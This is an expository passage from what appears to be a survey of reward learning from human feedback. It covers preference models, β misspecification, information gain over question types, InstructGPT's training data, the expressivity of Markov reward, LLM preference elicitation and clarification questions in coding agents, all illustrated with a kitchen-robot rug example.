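If people don't answer as the learner assumes, researchers can change the assumption. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue for this in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, because most learners treat people as nearly rational and their feedback as unbiased. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead keep the learner's formula for how people answer, and change the interface, the training or the question so that people's answers fit it better. They argue that any formula will fit people's answers imperfectly, and that a perfectly realistic one might be too difficult to compute with.

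They used the delivery van from the earlier test of partial return and regret. Participants learned what everything on the map was worth, then compared short clips. Control groups saw a neutral question. The other groups had one of these changes:

- The screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. In a follow-up, they learned this with the van but then judged a spaceship game with different rewards.
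- Only the question changed. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

In a further experiment, the van could enter one tunnel and come out of another at random, so a good decision could end badly. Regret is based on the decision, while a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, is based on where the van ended up. The question for this quantity was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

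| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Answers fit the target better? | Learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
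| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers can't work in practice, because a learner that already had them would not need to ask. Training had a strong effect as long as people stayed in the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people trained on regret got tired from learning to calculate it and then learning a new game, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. Regret training also had less room to change people's answers, since untrained people already answered much as the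 regret model predicts. Rewording the question had the weakest effect, though it is by far the easiest change to make.

The statistical tests for training compared two sets of 500 answers, but each set came from only ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the results more than the significance levels suggest. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment because they failed a test of understanding or made an obviously bad choice. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. The results apply only to people who understood a simple grid game well.

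Even a small effect of wording can change what the learner infers. In the two kitchen clips, one robot wanders away across a bare floor and the other leaves the rug by the best route. The respondent should choose the first robot if asked about immediate outcomes, because its partial return is −2 and the other's is −2 − w, but she should choose the second if asked about decision-making. If the learner treats her answer about decision-making as a judgement of partial return, it will infer that −2 − w is greater than −2 and therefore that w is negative, as if she wanted the robot to tread on her rug.

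### Whether the preference changes too

One objection is that people trained in this way no longer tell the learner what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person uses her reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. Someone who knows what the rug and the extra steps are worth to her can use the same values to answer two different questions.

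That is a fair description of their experiments, because they had told participants what a coin, a sheep and a destination were worth. But this also meant the experiments couldn't have detected a change in what people wanted. They show that people with a fixed reward function give different answers to different questions. A respondent who has never thought about the rug has no fixed values for it. If she forms her preference while answering, the question may affect that preference as well as her answer.

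Keeping the original question doesn't avoid this, since "Which path do you prefer?" is also a wording that people have to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system, because they wanted it to learn better norms. They also suggest collecting answers about both outcomes and decisions, because a learner can get information from each kind of answer that it can't get from the other.

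Other researchers want the question to change people's minds. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat program that helps a person work out what she means by a word such as "respectful". She watches an agent pick apples among its neighbours' orchards, then says whether it behaved respectfully and why. The program guesses what she is basing her judgement on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things to consider, such as whether it picks up rubbish. She can then revise her explanations.

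Of the 30 participants, 21 defined respect and nine judged ethical decisions by self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely, and the program captured them significantly more accurately than simpler systems did. This result is encouraging for personal reward models, but "accurately" means in agreement with the definition each person had reached by the end of the conversation.

In the kitchen, such a program might ask, "Do you also care whether the rug stays clean?" The respondent would probably say yes, which would fix the designer's omission. But her answer wouldn't show whether the question had reminded her of a preference or given her a new one. The program could check by showing her routes A and B a week later without mentioning the rug.

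## How much each answer tells the learner, from 2020

If the respondent picks route B over route A a week after that conversation, her choice gives the learner unprompted evidence about w. The learner has to work out how strong this evidence is and whether it would have learned more by asking her to steer the robot. To do this, it needs one formula that covers both kinds of answer. Jeon and colleagues proposed one in 2020.

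### Every answer as a choice

They treat an answer as a *reward-rational choice*. The respondent picks one option from a set, and the more an option is worth to her, the more likely she is to pick it. The learner needs a list of the options she could have picked. It also has to know which trajectories each option stands for, because a reward function can score a route across the kitchen but not a sentence or a thumbs-up. The probability that she picks option c is then

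P(c | w) = e^(β × R(c)) / Σ e^(β × R(c′))

where R(c) is the average return of the trajectories that c stands for, β is the rationality parameter, and the sum covers every option c′. If the options are two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Kind of question | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Define a goal state | Every goal state she could have named | All trajectories that end there, equally likely |
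| Show a trajectory | Every trajectory she could have shown | Itself |
| State a task | Every instruction she could have given | All trajectories that obey it, equally likely |
| Judge an outcome | Approve or disapprove | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| Rank trajectories | The trajectories on show | Itself |

The row for goal states extends the row for instructions, since Jeon and colleagues don't list goals separately. In the table, disapproval means a preference for what the person expected, because studies show that people reward and punish a learner relative to their expectations. If she expected route B and gives route C a thumbs-down, the learner can conclude that B is probably better than C.

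Predictions don't fit the formula, because the returns in it would be the agent's, not hers. Marks out of 10 also fit badly, and Baur and colleagues use a different formula for them. They assume that she has a private, slightly noisy impression of the return, and that each mark covers a range of impressions. The learner estimates the boundaries between the ranges, which needn't be equally wide.

The formula also covers a person's unprompted behaviour. If she switches the robot off, she has chosen between switching it off and doing nothing, and "off" stands for the robot staying where it is. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of response she chooses can also be informative. If she could have nudged the robot but switched it off instead, a nudge was probably not enough.

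They justify the exponential with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. If the learner knows only how far her choices fall short of the best one on average, the formula gives the distribution that fits this fact and assumes as little else as possible. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. When w is 2, a β of 1 describes someone whose routes are worth about half a point less than B on average, and a β of 0 describes someone who picks at random and loses 1.5 points on average.

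### What one answer does to the estimate

Suppose the learner assigns a probability of one half to each of two values of w, 0.5 and 2, and assumes a β of 1. It asks the respondent to show a route.

| She shows | Chance if w = 0.5 | Chance if w = 2 | Probability of w = 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9% | 0.15 |
| B | 18% | 64% | 0.78 |
| C | 30% | 24% | 0.44 |
| D | 1% | 3% | 0.78 |

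The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For B, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.18), or 0.78. The pointless detour D is equally good evidence. Neither route touches the rug, so their returns don't depend on w, and she is about three and a half times as likely to take either if w is 2.

If the learner instead asks her to compare A and B, she answers "B over A" with a probability of 27% if w is 0.5 and 88% if w is 2. That answer raises the probability of w = 2 to 0.77, almost as much as the demonstration did. "A over B" would lower it to 0.14.

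These figures depend on the list of options. If she believes that chairs are blocking the rug, she is choosing only between B and D, and her demonstration of B is no evidence about w. A learner that assumes she considered all four routes will still move to 0.78. A comparison avoids this problem because both options are on the screen.

Averaging over trajectories also has odd effects. Suppose she could give only two instructions, "take the cup to the sink" and "take the cup to the sink and stay off the rug". The longer instruction raises the probability of w = 2 to only 0.67, because it also permits D, which lowers its average return.

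### Expected information gain

A learner choosing between questions has to compare them before receiving the answers. It can measure its uncertainty about w in *bits*. If two values of w are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if w is certain, it is 0 bits.

After "B over A", 0.78 bits of uncertainty remain, and after "A over B", 0.58. The learner expects the first answer 57% of the time and the second 43%, so on average it will be left with 0.70 bits. The *expected information gain* of the question is the difference, 0.30 bits. In general,

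expected gain = Σ P(w) Σ P(c | w) log₂ [P(c | w) / P(c)]

where the first sum covers the possible values of w, the second covers the possible answers c, and P(c) is the overall probability of the answer. An answer contributes a lot if it is much more likely under one value of w than it is overall.

| Question | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| Compare A and B | 0.30 |
| Show a route | 0.22 |
| Compare A and D | 0.11 |
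| Compare A and C | 0.09 |
| Compare B and C | 0.09 |
| Compare C and D | 0.02 |
| Compare B and D | 0 |
| Define a goal state | 0 |

"With the cup in the sink" gives the learner no information because the learner expects to hear it whatever w is. The demonstration gives less information than the best comparison, mainly because she shows route C about a quarter of the time, and that route leaves the learner almost as uncertain as before.

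But the demonstration is more informative than the other five comparisons, and a pair picked at random gives only 0.10 bits on average, so comparing is better only if someone picks the right pair. The example also favours comparisons because there is only 1 bit to learn. A question with two possible answers can give at most 1 bit, while a demonstration chosen from four routes could give up to 2 bits if there were more to learn.

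Information gain differs from the value of information, which Chajewska and colleagues used for medical decisions and which measures how much better the decision is likely to be. Here, comparing A and B scores higher than a demonstration on both measures, and should improve the robot's return by 0.25 points on average, against 0.16 for the demonstration. The measures would differ if the learner already knew that w was between 2 and 4. Learning w more precisely would provide information but wouldn't improve the decision, because B is the best route throughout that range. In a hallway where the detour is longer, the same information might change the decision, so a learner that will work in many places has more reason to use information gain.

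### Choosing the kind of question

Jeon and colleagues tested a learner that could choose between demonstrations and comparisons in small grid worlds with three unknown reward weights. It did best by asking for demonstrations first and then comparisons to refine its estimate. The simulated respondents made no mistakes, and the learner chose the question that would leave the fewest reward functions still possible, rather than measuring information in bits.

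Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes a system called INQUIRE that does count them. It chooses between demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no judgements as follows:

1. It keeps a large set of guesses about the reward weights and generates random trajectories from the robot's current position.
2. For each kind of question, it finds the version with the highest expected information gain. For comparisons, this means searching all the pairs of trajectories.
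3. It divides each gain by the logarithm of the question's cost to the respondent.
4. It asks the question with the highest result, then updates its guesses to fit all the answers so far.

Callaghan tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza. When all questions were assumed to take the same effort to answer, INQUIRE asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons in the three problems that allowed demonstrations. In the fourth, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average, it learned more accurate rewards than either agents limited to one kind of question or a method that always asks for three demonstrations first.

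The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting position. A person who has already shown the best route from there will probably show it again, so further demonstrations add little. INQUIRE can detect this and switch to another kind of question.

Its costs were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no answer, and with these costs it asked more yes-or-no questions. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration that costs twice as much as a comparison needs only 1.3 times the information to be chosen. Callaghan offers the numbers as an example, and they won't suit every task. In Koppol and colleagues' own spacecraft task, people took longer to compare two landings than to demonstrate one.

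INQUIRE also used a β of 20 for every kind of question and got its answers from a program that made no errors. Callaghan suggests setting β separately for each kind, because a person who gives the wrong yes-or-no answer can teach the robot the opposite of what they meant, while a clumsy demonstration may still complete the task.

### If the answers never ran out

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons would leave the least ambiguity of any kind of answer if the respondent had unlimited patience. *Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who already knows the right answer can best convey it to a learner.

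The proof assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, so each answer rules out some reward functions completely. A demonstration of B shows that B is at least as good as A, C and D. Comparisons can establish the same three facts, so any reward function that agrees with every comparison also agrees with every demonstration. But comparisons can also rank two routes when neither is the best, which is why they set an upper limit on w in the kitchen example and demonstrations of B didn't.

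The argument for corrections is similar. A correction shows that one trajectory is better than another from the same starting point. A comparison can show the same thing, and can also rank trajectories that start in different places. An emergency stop only compares a trajectory with a version of itself that ends early.

This proves that comparisons never leave more ambiguity. To prove that they leave strictly less, Larian and colleagues must assume that at least one comparison rules out reward functions that the other kind of answer would allow. The kitchen example doesn't meet this assumption for corrections. All four routes start in the same place, so the respondent could correct D to A and give the learner the same upper limit on w. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher can compare any two trajectories possible in the environment.

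The ranking of answer types changes when the number of answers is limited. In a small grid world, Larian and colleagues found that with five answers of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 answers for similar precision, while corrections and stops still left a wide range of reward functions possible after 20. One demonstration rules out many alternatives, which also explains why INQUIRE usually started by asking for one.

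They also prove that unlimited answers may not be enough if they all come from one environment. For example, no answer about a kitchen without a rug can reveal w. Their algorithm therefore picks a set of environments that together expose as many differences as possible, and then picks the answers. They tried it on two kinds of grid world with 50 layouts each, and tested the learned rewards on ten layouts that the teacher hadn't used. The resulting policies were optimal or nearly so, whereas answers picked at random from all the layouts usually led to worse ones.

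In the version with lava, randomly chosen stops were more useful than randomly chosen comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, but two random trajectories usually touch the same amount of lava. Comparing B with D in the kitchen is uninformative for the same reason. The algorithm avoids such questions by using the true reward function, which a robot that is still learning doesn't have.

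### Simulations with more kinds of answer

Experiments with many answers haven't shown comparisons to be consistently best. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated answer, using 10,000 items of each. They then trained agents on the learned rewards in ten environments, including some where robots walk or swim and others where cars merge into traffic.

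| Kind of answer | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Converted the return of a 50-step segment into a mark from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher return |
| Demonstration | Recorded a well-trained agent |
| Correction | Had that agent redo a segment, and kept the result if it was better |
| Description | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave each group its average reward |
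| Comparison of descriptions | Picked the group with the higher average reward |

Other kinds of answers often matched or beat comparisons. The two based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In that task and one of the walking tasks, agents trained on learned rewards still performed much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

Descriptions do well because they state the rewards directly. In the kitchen, the respondent would have to say that a step on the rug is worth −3 and a step on the bare floor −1, which immediately reveals w. But she could not put a number on the rug, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

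Collecting 10,000 items of each kind of answer would also take different amounts of effort. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds per pair, so 10,000 comparisons would take someone about 11 hours. Demonstrations would take far longer, and few people could steer a simulated humanoid through one good run.

The experiments also showed that a learned reward function can be useful without being accurate. In the humanoid task, agents using rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones performed almost as well as the expert. In another task, the correlation was high but the agents performed badly. A method that identifies w precisely may therefore not produce the best-behaved robot.

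Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models. This matched the best single kind of answer in one task but was no better than average in another. Baur and colleagues argue that separately trained models score behaviour on different scales, so averaging their predictions mixes those scales. Their method, MAVRL, fits one reward function to all the answers, using a different probability formula for each kind. The chance of an emergency stop, for example, rises as the robot's mistakes add up.

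They tested it with simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in six environments, and no single kind worked best in all of them. Demonstrations did best when rewards were rare, and ratings did best at balancing a pole. Comparisons were fairly weak alone but helped when combined with other kinds. Using all four together gave the best or nearly the best results in four of the six environments.

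Part of the benefit of combining kinds of question came from having more answers in total. When Baur and colleagues kept the number of answers fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks, but in the grid worlds, asking only one informative kind was often better. So a combination seems useful when nobody knows in advance which kind of question suits the task.

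### When the learner trusts an answer too much

All these calculations depend on β. Suppose w is 2, but the respondent once shows route A by mistake. How much this misleads the learner depends on how reliable it assumes she is.

| Assumed β | Probability of w = 2 after she shows B | After she shows A by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

Setting β too low keeps the learner uncertain for longer than necessary, while setting it too high means that one mistaken answer almost rules out the person's true preferences.

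Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that this asymmetry is general. If the respondent never makes mistakes, her true reward function fits her answers as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. When she does make a mistake, the probability of her answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend assuming a β that is too low rather than too high. Many earlier methods used a β of 1 for everything.

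They also tried estimating β. The respondent first answers questions about a reward function that the learner has already been given, and the learner picks the β that best explains those answers. In grid worlds with simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, a learner that estimated β from 20 such answers did about as well as one given the true β. A learner that fixed β at 1 did much worse when the respondent was unreliable.

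The most informative kind of question also depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated respondent was reliable, and comparisons when she was not. Ghosal and colleagues explain that an unreliable person who can show anything will often show something uninformative, like route C, while a comparison can leave such options out. The usual advice to start with demonstrations and finish with comparisons therefore seems sound for someone who demonstrates well, but a person who struggles with the joystick may do better with comparisons from the start.

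When β differs between kinds of question, assuming the wrong value can also make the learner choose poor questions. In one test, the simulated respondent had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. When the learner assumed a β of 1 for both, it underrated comparisons, and much of its loss came from choosing poor questions rather than misreading the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference to learning from the comparisons, which people nearly always answered correctly. Estimating β helped most when the robot could choose what to ask. The study shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because it had few participants and the controls were designed to be difficult.

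Baur and colleagues found that a learner with all four kinds of answer kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds when they made simulated comparisons noisier than it assumed. Errors in ratings or stops did no more damage than errors in comparisons. But when demonstrations were noisier than assumed, performance fell to between 38% and 50%. The learner had 64 comparisons but only one demonstration in these worlds, so it had no other demonstration to check a bad one against.

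### Mistakes that β can't describe

A more basic objection is that people don't choose at random around the best option, so no value of β is right. If the respondent who always clips one rug tile gives ten demonstrations, the probability of w = 2 falls to 0.08 with a β of 1 and to 0.36 with a β of 0.2, so a lower β slows the learner's move toward the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated respondents who were short-sighted, paid too much attention to the most intense moment, or overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Estimating β reduced the harm from the first two biases, though a learner that knew the exact bias usually did much better. It didn't help with optimism. The β that best fitted an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so estimating it on a known reward function was little help with the next one. Strong optimism also produced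 behaviour that the formula couldn't match with any reward function.

Extreme short-sightedness was a problem for a different reason. The formula fit the behaviour well, but it fit equally well with nearly every reward function, so the learner couldn't tell which was true. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that the learner has understood someone.

The result of the exponential formula also depends on how the learner lists the options. Suppose the learner counts route B twice because she could carry the cup in either hand. Her demonstration of B then raises the probability of w = 2 to 0.72 instead of 0.78, although nothing about her or the rug has changed.

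The formula can still be useful despite these objections. Ghosal and colleagues found that an estimated β was better than a default one for most of the biases they tried, and a designer who rejects the formula still needs some way to weigh a demonstration against a comparison. But a figure such as 0.30 bits is correct only if people answer as the formula assumes, so it should guide the choice of question more than the learner's confidence in the result.

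### What simulated respondents can't show

Most of the evidence for one kind of question or another comes from programs that answer by looking up the true reward function. Such a test can show that a learner can recover a reward function from answers of a known quality, but not how good people's answers will be. Metz and colleagues added noise of comparable size to all six kinds of answer, which assumes that people find them about equally hard. If people are good at comparing but bad at demonstrating, the order of the results could change.

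Unlike a program, a person may also misread a question, get bored or make up their mind while answering. Metz and colleagues, Baur and colleagues and Callaghan all say the next step is to use human answers.

Measuring β for a real person is also awkward. Ghosal and colleagues asked participants to pretend to have a given reward function, and they acknowledge that this may be difficult in other settings. Someone earning points for avoiding an imaginary rug may be more or less careful than she would be with her own. A learner could estimate β and w together from ordinary answers, but it can't separate the two using her choices among A, B and C.

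Asking her to compare B with D would help, because her answer depends on β but not on w. With a β of 1 she would choose B 95% of the time, and with a β of 0.2 only 65%. A few such questions would show how reliably she compares routes, but the learner would have to find out separately how well she steers.

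## Stating tasks in words, from 2022

A respondent who can't steer an agent well or compare behaviours reliably can still write "Take the cup to the sink and stay off the rug". For a long time, machines could do little with such a sentence. STRIPS needed its goal in formal logic. Rosie learned chores from typed instructions, but only in very limited English. Other researchers trained agents to follow directions around simulated buildings, but each of these systems could handle only sentences about one small domain.

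Large language models can process almost any sentence because they learn from vast amounts of text. But a model trained only to predict the next words of a web page will not necessarily follow an instruction. It may respond to a request by adding another request.

### The data behind InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the data. Customers didn't often send GPT-3 instructions, so 40 contractors who had passed a screening test began by writing *prompts*, the texts a user gives the model. Some prompts were any task the contractor could think of, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses customers had described when applying for access. Most of the later prompts came from customers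 trying early versions of InstructGPT, with a limit of 200 per customer.

| Dataset | Prompts | What people added | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 | A written answer | Teaching GPT-3 to imitate good answers |
| Rankings | 33,000 | An order of the model's own answers | Training a reward model |
| Practice | 31,000 | Nothing | Reinforcement learning, with scores from the reward model |

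This method combines three of the six kinds of question. Customers stated tasks, and contractors demonstrated and ranked answers. The contractors therefore had to guess what a customer meant. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

The important change is that InstructGPT's reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so the same model can score answers to prompts that no contractor has seen. The kitchen learner estimates w for only one task, and would have to start again if the respondent wanted the floor mopped. Once InstructGPT's reward model has learned from enough prompts, a user can specify a new task by writing a sentence, without answering any further questions.

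Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when comparing them with those of GPT-3 at the same size. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the training data. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in an instruction. Contractors from the same hiring process made most of these judgements, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

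### Three meanings of "task"

A model that follows a sentence still has to work out what the sentence means. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns from rewards. They separate what a task is from how Alice can convey it to Bob, and give three definitions of a task.

| Meaning | In the kitchen |
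|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | B and D are acceptable, A and C are not |
| An order over policies | B is best, then C, then A, then D |
| An order over trajectories | Any run that reaches the sink within six steps is better than any that takes longer |

The orders can be partial, so Alice may leave some pairs unranked. The difference between the two orders matters when chance is involved, because the same policy can then produce both good and bad runs.

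Abel and colleagues wanted a task description to include more than a goal or a best policy, because neither shows which failures are worse. If the task is to reach a goal as quickly as possible, an agent that walks into a fire and one that never leaves the starting square have both failed, but Alice would surely prefer the second.

The respondent's sentence about the cup and the rug most naturally describes a set of permitted routes. That set includes D, which she likes least at her true w of 2, so the sentence misstates her preferences. Every permitted route has a higher return than every forbidden one only if C's return of 5 − w is below D's return of 1, which requires a w above 4. A learner that took her literally would therefore infer a w more than twice its true value, overestimating how much she minds about the rug. She presumably meant "stay off the rug if you can do so without much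 trouble", which is closer to an order.

### Tasks that no such reward can express

The second question is whether a reward function can convey every task. Abel and colleagues prove that it can't if the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action (or on those and the next state), as it usually does in reinforcement learning. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

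In a smaller version, the kitchen robot goes through two doorways on every trip and can keep to the left or the right in each. The respondent wants it to keep to the same side in both, so that people coming the other way know where to walk, but she doesn't mind which side. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b in the first doorway, and c and d in the second.

| First doorway, second doorway | Total reward | Acceptable? |
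|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second, which is impossible whatever numbers are chosen.

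The problem disappears if the robot's description of the second doorway includes which side it took in the first, because the reward can then depend on whether the sides match. A *reward machine* keeps this kind of record and changes the rewards according to what has already happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, using a similar two-state example, that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", can express that ordering too. But when nothing is left to chance, a formula in that logic only separates the policies that satisfy it from those that don't, so it can't express the respondent's full ranking of four routes. Another option is to give the agent several reward numbers at once instead of one. *On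 the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards of this kind can describe any set of policies that don't choose at random.

Abel and colleagues also wrote a program that finds a suitable Markov reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in very small worlds. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their tasks at random, so these experiments don't show how often the problem will come up in practice. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, whereas the sentence "keep to the same side" needs no change when the robot moves to another house.

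The limit matters less for a language model that writes answers. InstructGPT's reward model scores an answer as a whole, so it can score an answer higher for using one spelling of "colour" throughout, British or American, than for mixing the two.

### Letting the model ask the questions

Most problems with written tasks arise simply because people leave things out. A language model can ask about what is missing. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this method *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. GPT-4 interviews a person, and each question can build on the earlier answers. The study compared three kinds of question.

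| Kind of question | An example from the study | A kitchen version |
|---|---|---|
| Open | What the person does for fun, and why | "What should the robot be careful about on the way?" |
| Yes or no | "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" | "May the robot cross the rug?" |
| Generated edge case | Whether the person would read an invented article about fusion cooking | "Going round would take ten more steps. Should the robot cross one tile?" |

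A learner would get different information from each version of the kitchen question. The respondent may bring up the rug in answer to the open question, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. She would probably answer no to the second question, which would suggest that the rug is always forbidden. She would answer yes to the third, which would show that w is below 10.

The study covered three domains, chosen because people differ in what they want: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. 388 people took part, with 20 to 30 for each combination of domain and method. Some answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, and in the article domain two further groups labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set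 of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier responses.

Success was measured by the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the kitchen respondent would accept route A, and lowers this to 0.1 after she says that the robot may not cross the rug. If she then rejects A, the probability of her actual answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Li and colleagues also wanted to reward speed, so they plotted the gain minute by minute and measured the area under the curve. A gain of 0.4 that arrives after one minute and lasts until minute five gives an area of about 1.6, while the same gain arriving after four minutes gives only 0.4.

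In all three domains, GPT-4 guessed better with the interviews than with no information, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the edge cases. The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons when speed counted and in six of ten when it didn't. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every domain, but the bread domain had too few people to be sure. For articles, the open questions did significantly better than having people label existing articles.

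Participants also rated how mentally demanding their part was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes-or-no questions.

The paragraphs about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This could be chance, but some people had stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A generated case could have revealed this mistake during the interview, while an open question might only have led the person to repeat the rule.

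Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences by comparing the final judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph. Similar proportions of the two groups said yes to each case. This suggests that the interviews did not push people in one direction overall, but the comparison could not detect opposite shifts that cancelled out.

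### Coding agents with half an instruction

In these interviews, asking was the model's only job. An agent in the middle of a job first has to notice that something is missing, and it can always guess instead. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this with the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each problem as a vague summary without the details that a programmer would need. Six models then worked under three conditions:

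- In the first, the agent had the full description.
- In the second, it had only the summary and could not ask anything.
- In the third, it had the summary and had to put questions to a simulated user, with no more than three exchanges. The user was GPT-4o with the full description, and replied that it didn't have the information if the description didn't include the answer.

All six models did significantly better with questions than without them, and significantly better still with the full description. Questions raised the number of solved problems by up to 74%. The model with that gain had therefore lost more than two-fifths of its possible successes when given only the vague summary.

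The table shows how close each model came to its score with the full description, and how many questions it asked. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agent received either the full description or the summary and could decide whether to ask. A model that asked whenever it received a summary, and only then, would score 100%, and one that never asked would score 50%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three instructions that encouraged questions with different strength, and the table gives each model's best result.

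| Model | Score with questions, as a share of its full-description score | Questions per problem | Correct decisions about whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 4.0 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Up to 80% | 3.8 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Up to 80% | 3.5 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59% | 4.6 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 2.6 | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Not stated | 6.0 | 50% |

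Most of these models could make good use of answers but were poor at deciding when they needed them. In the separate test, Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions even under the strongest encouragement. Under the same encouragement, Llama asked questions in 93% of the cases where it already had the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the vague summaries when it was merely allowed to ask questions, and 18% when it was told that success depended on asking them.

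The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as exactly what the user saw go wrong. DeepSeek asked for details of the code that a user would be unlikely to know. A kitchen robot with the Sonnet models' habit would look for the sink on its own but ask about the rug, because it couldn't learn by driving around whether anyone minds about the rug.

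In some cases, the agent also asked which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where the user named the files and 38% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names, and often searched for the files anyway. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of problems may also have differed in difficulty.

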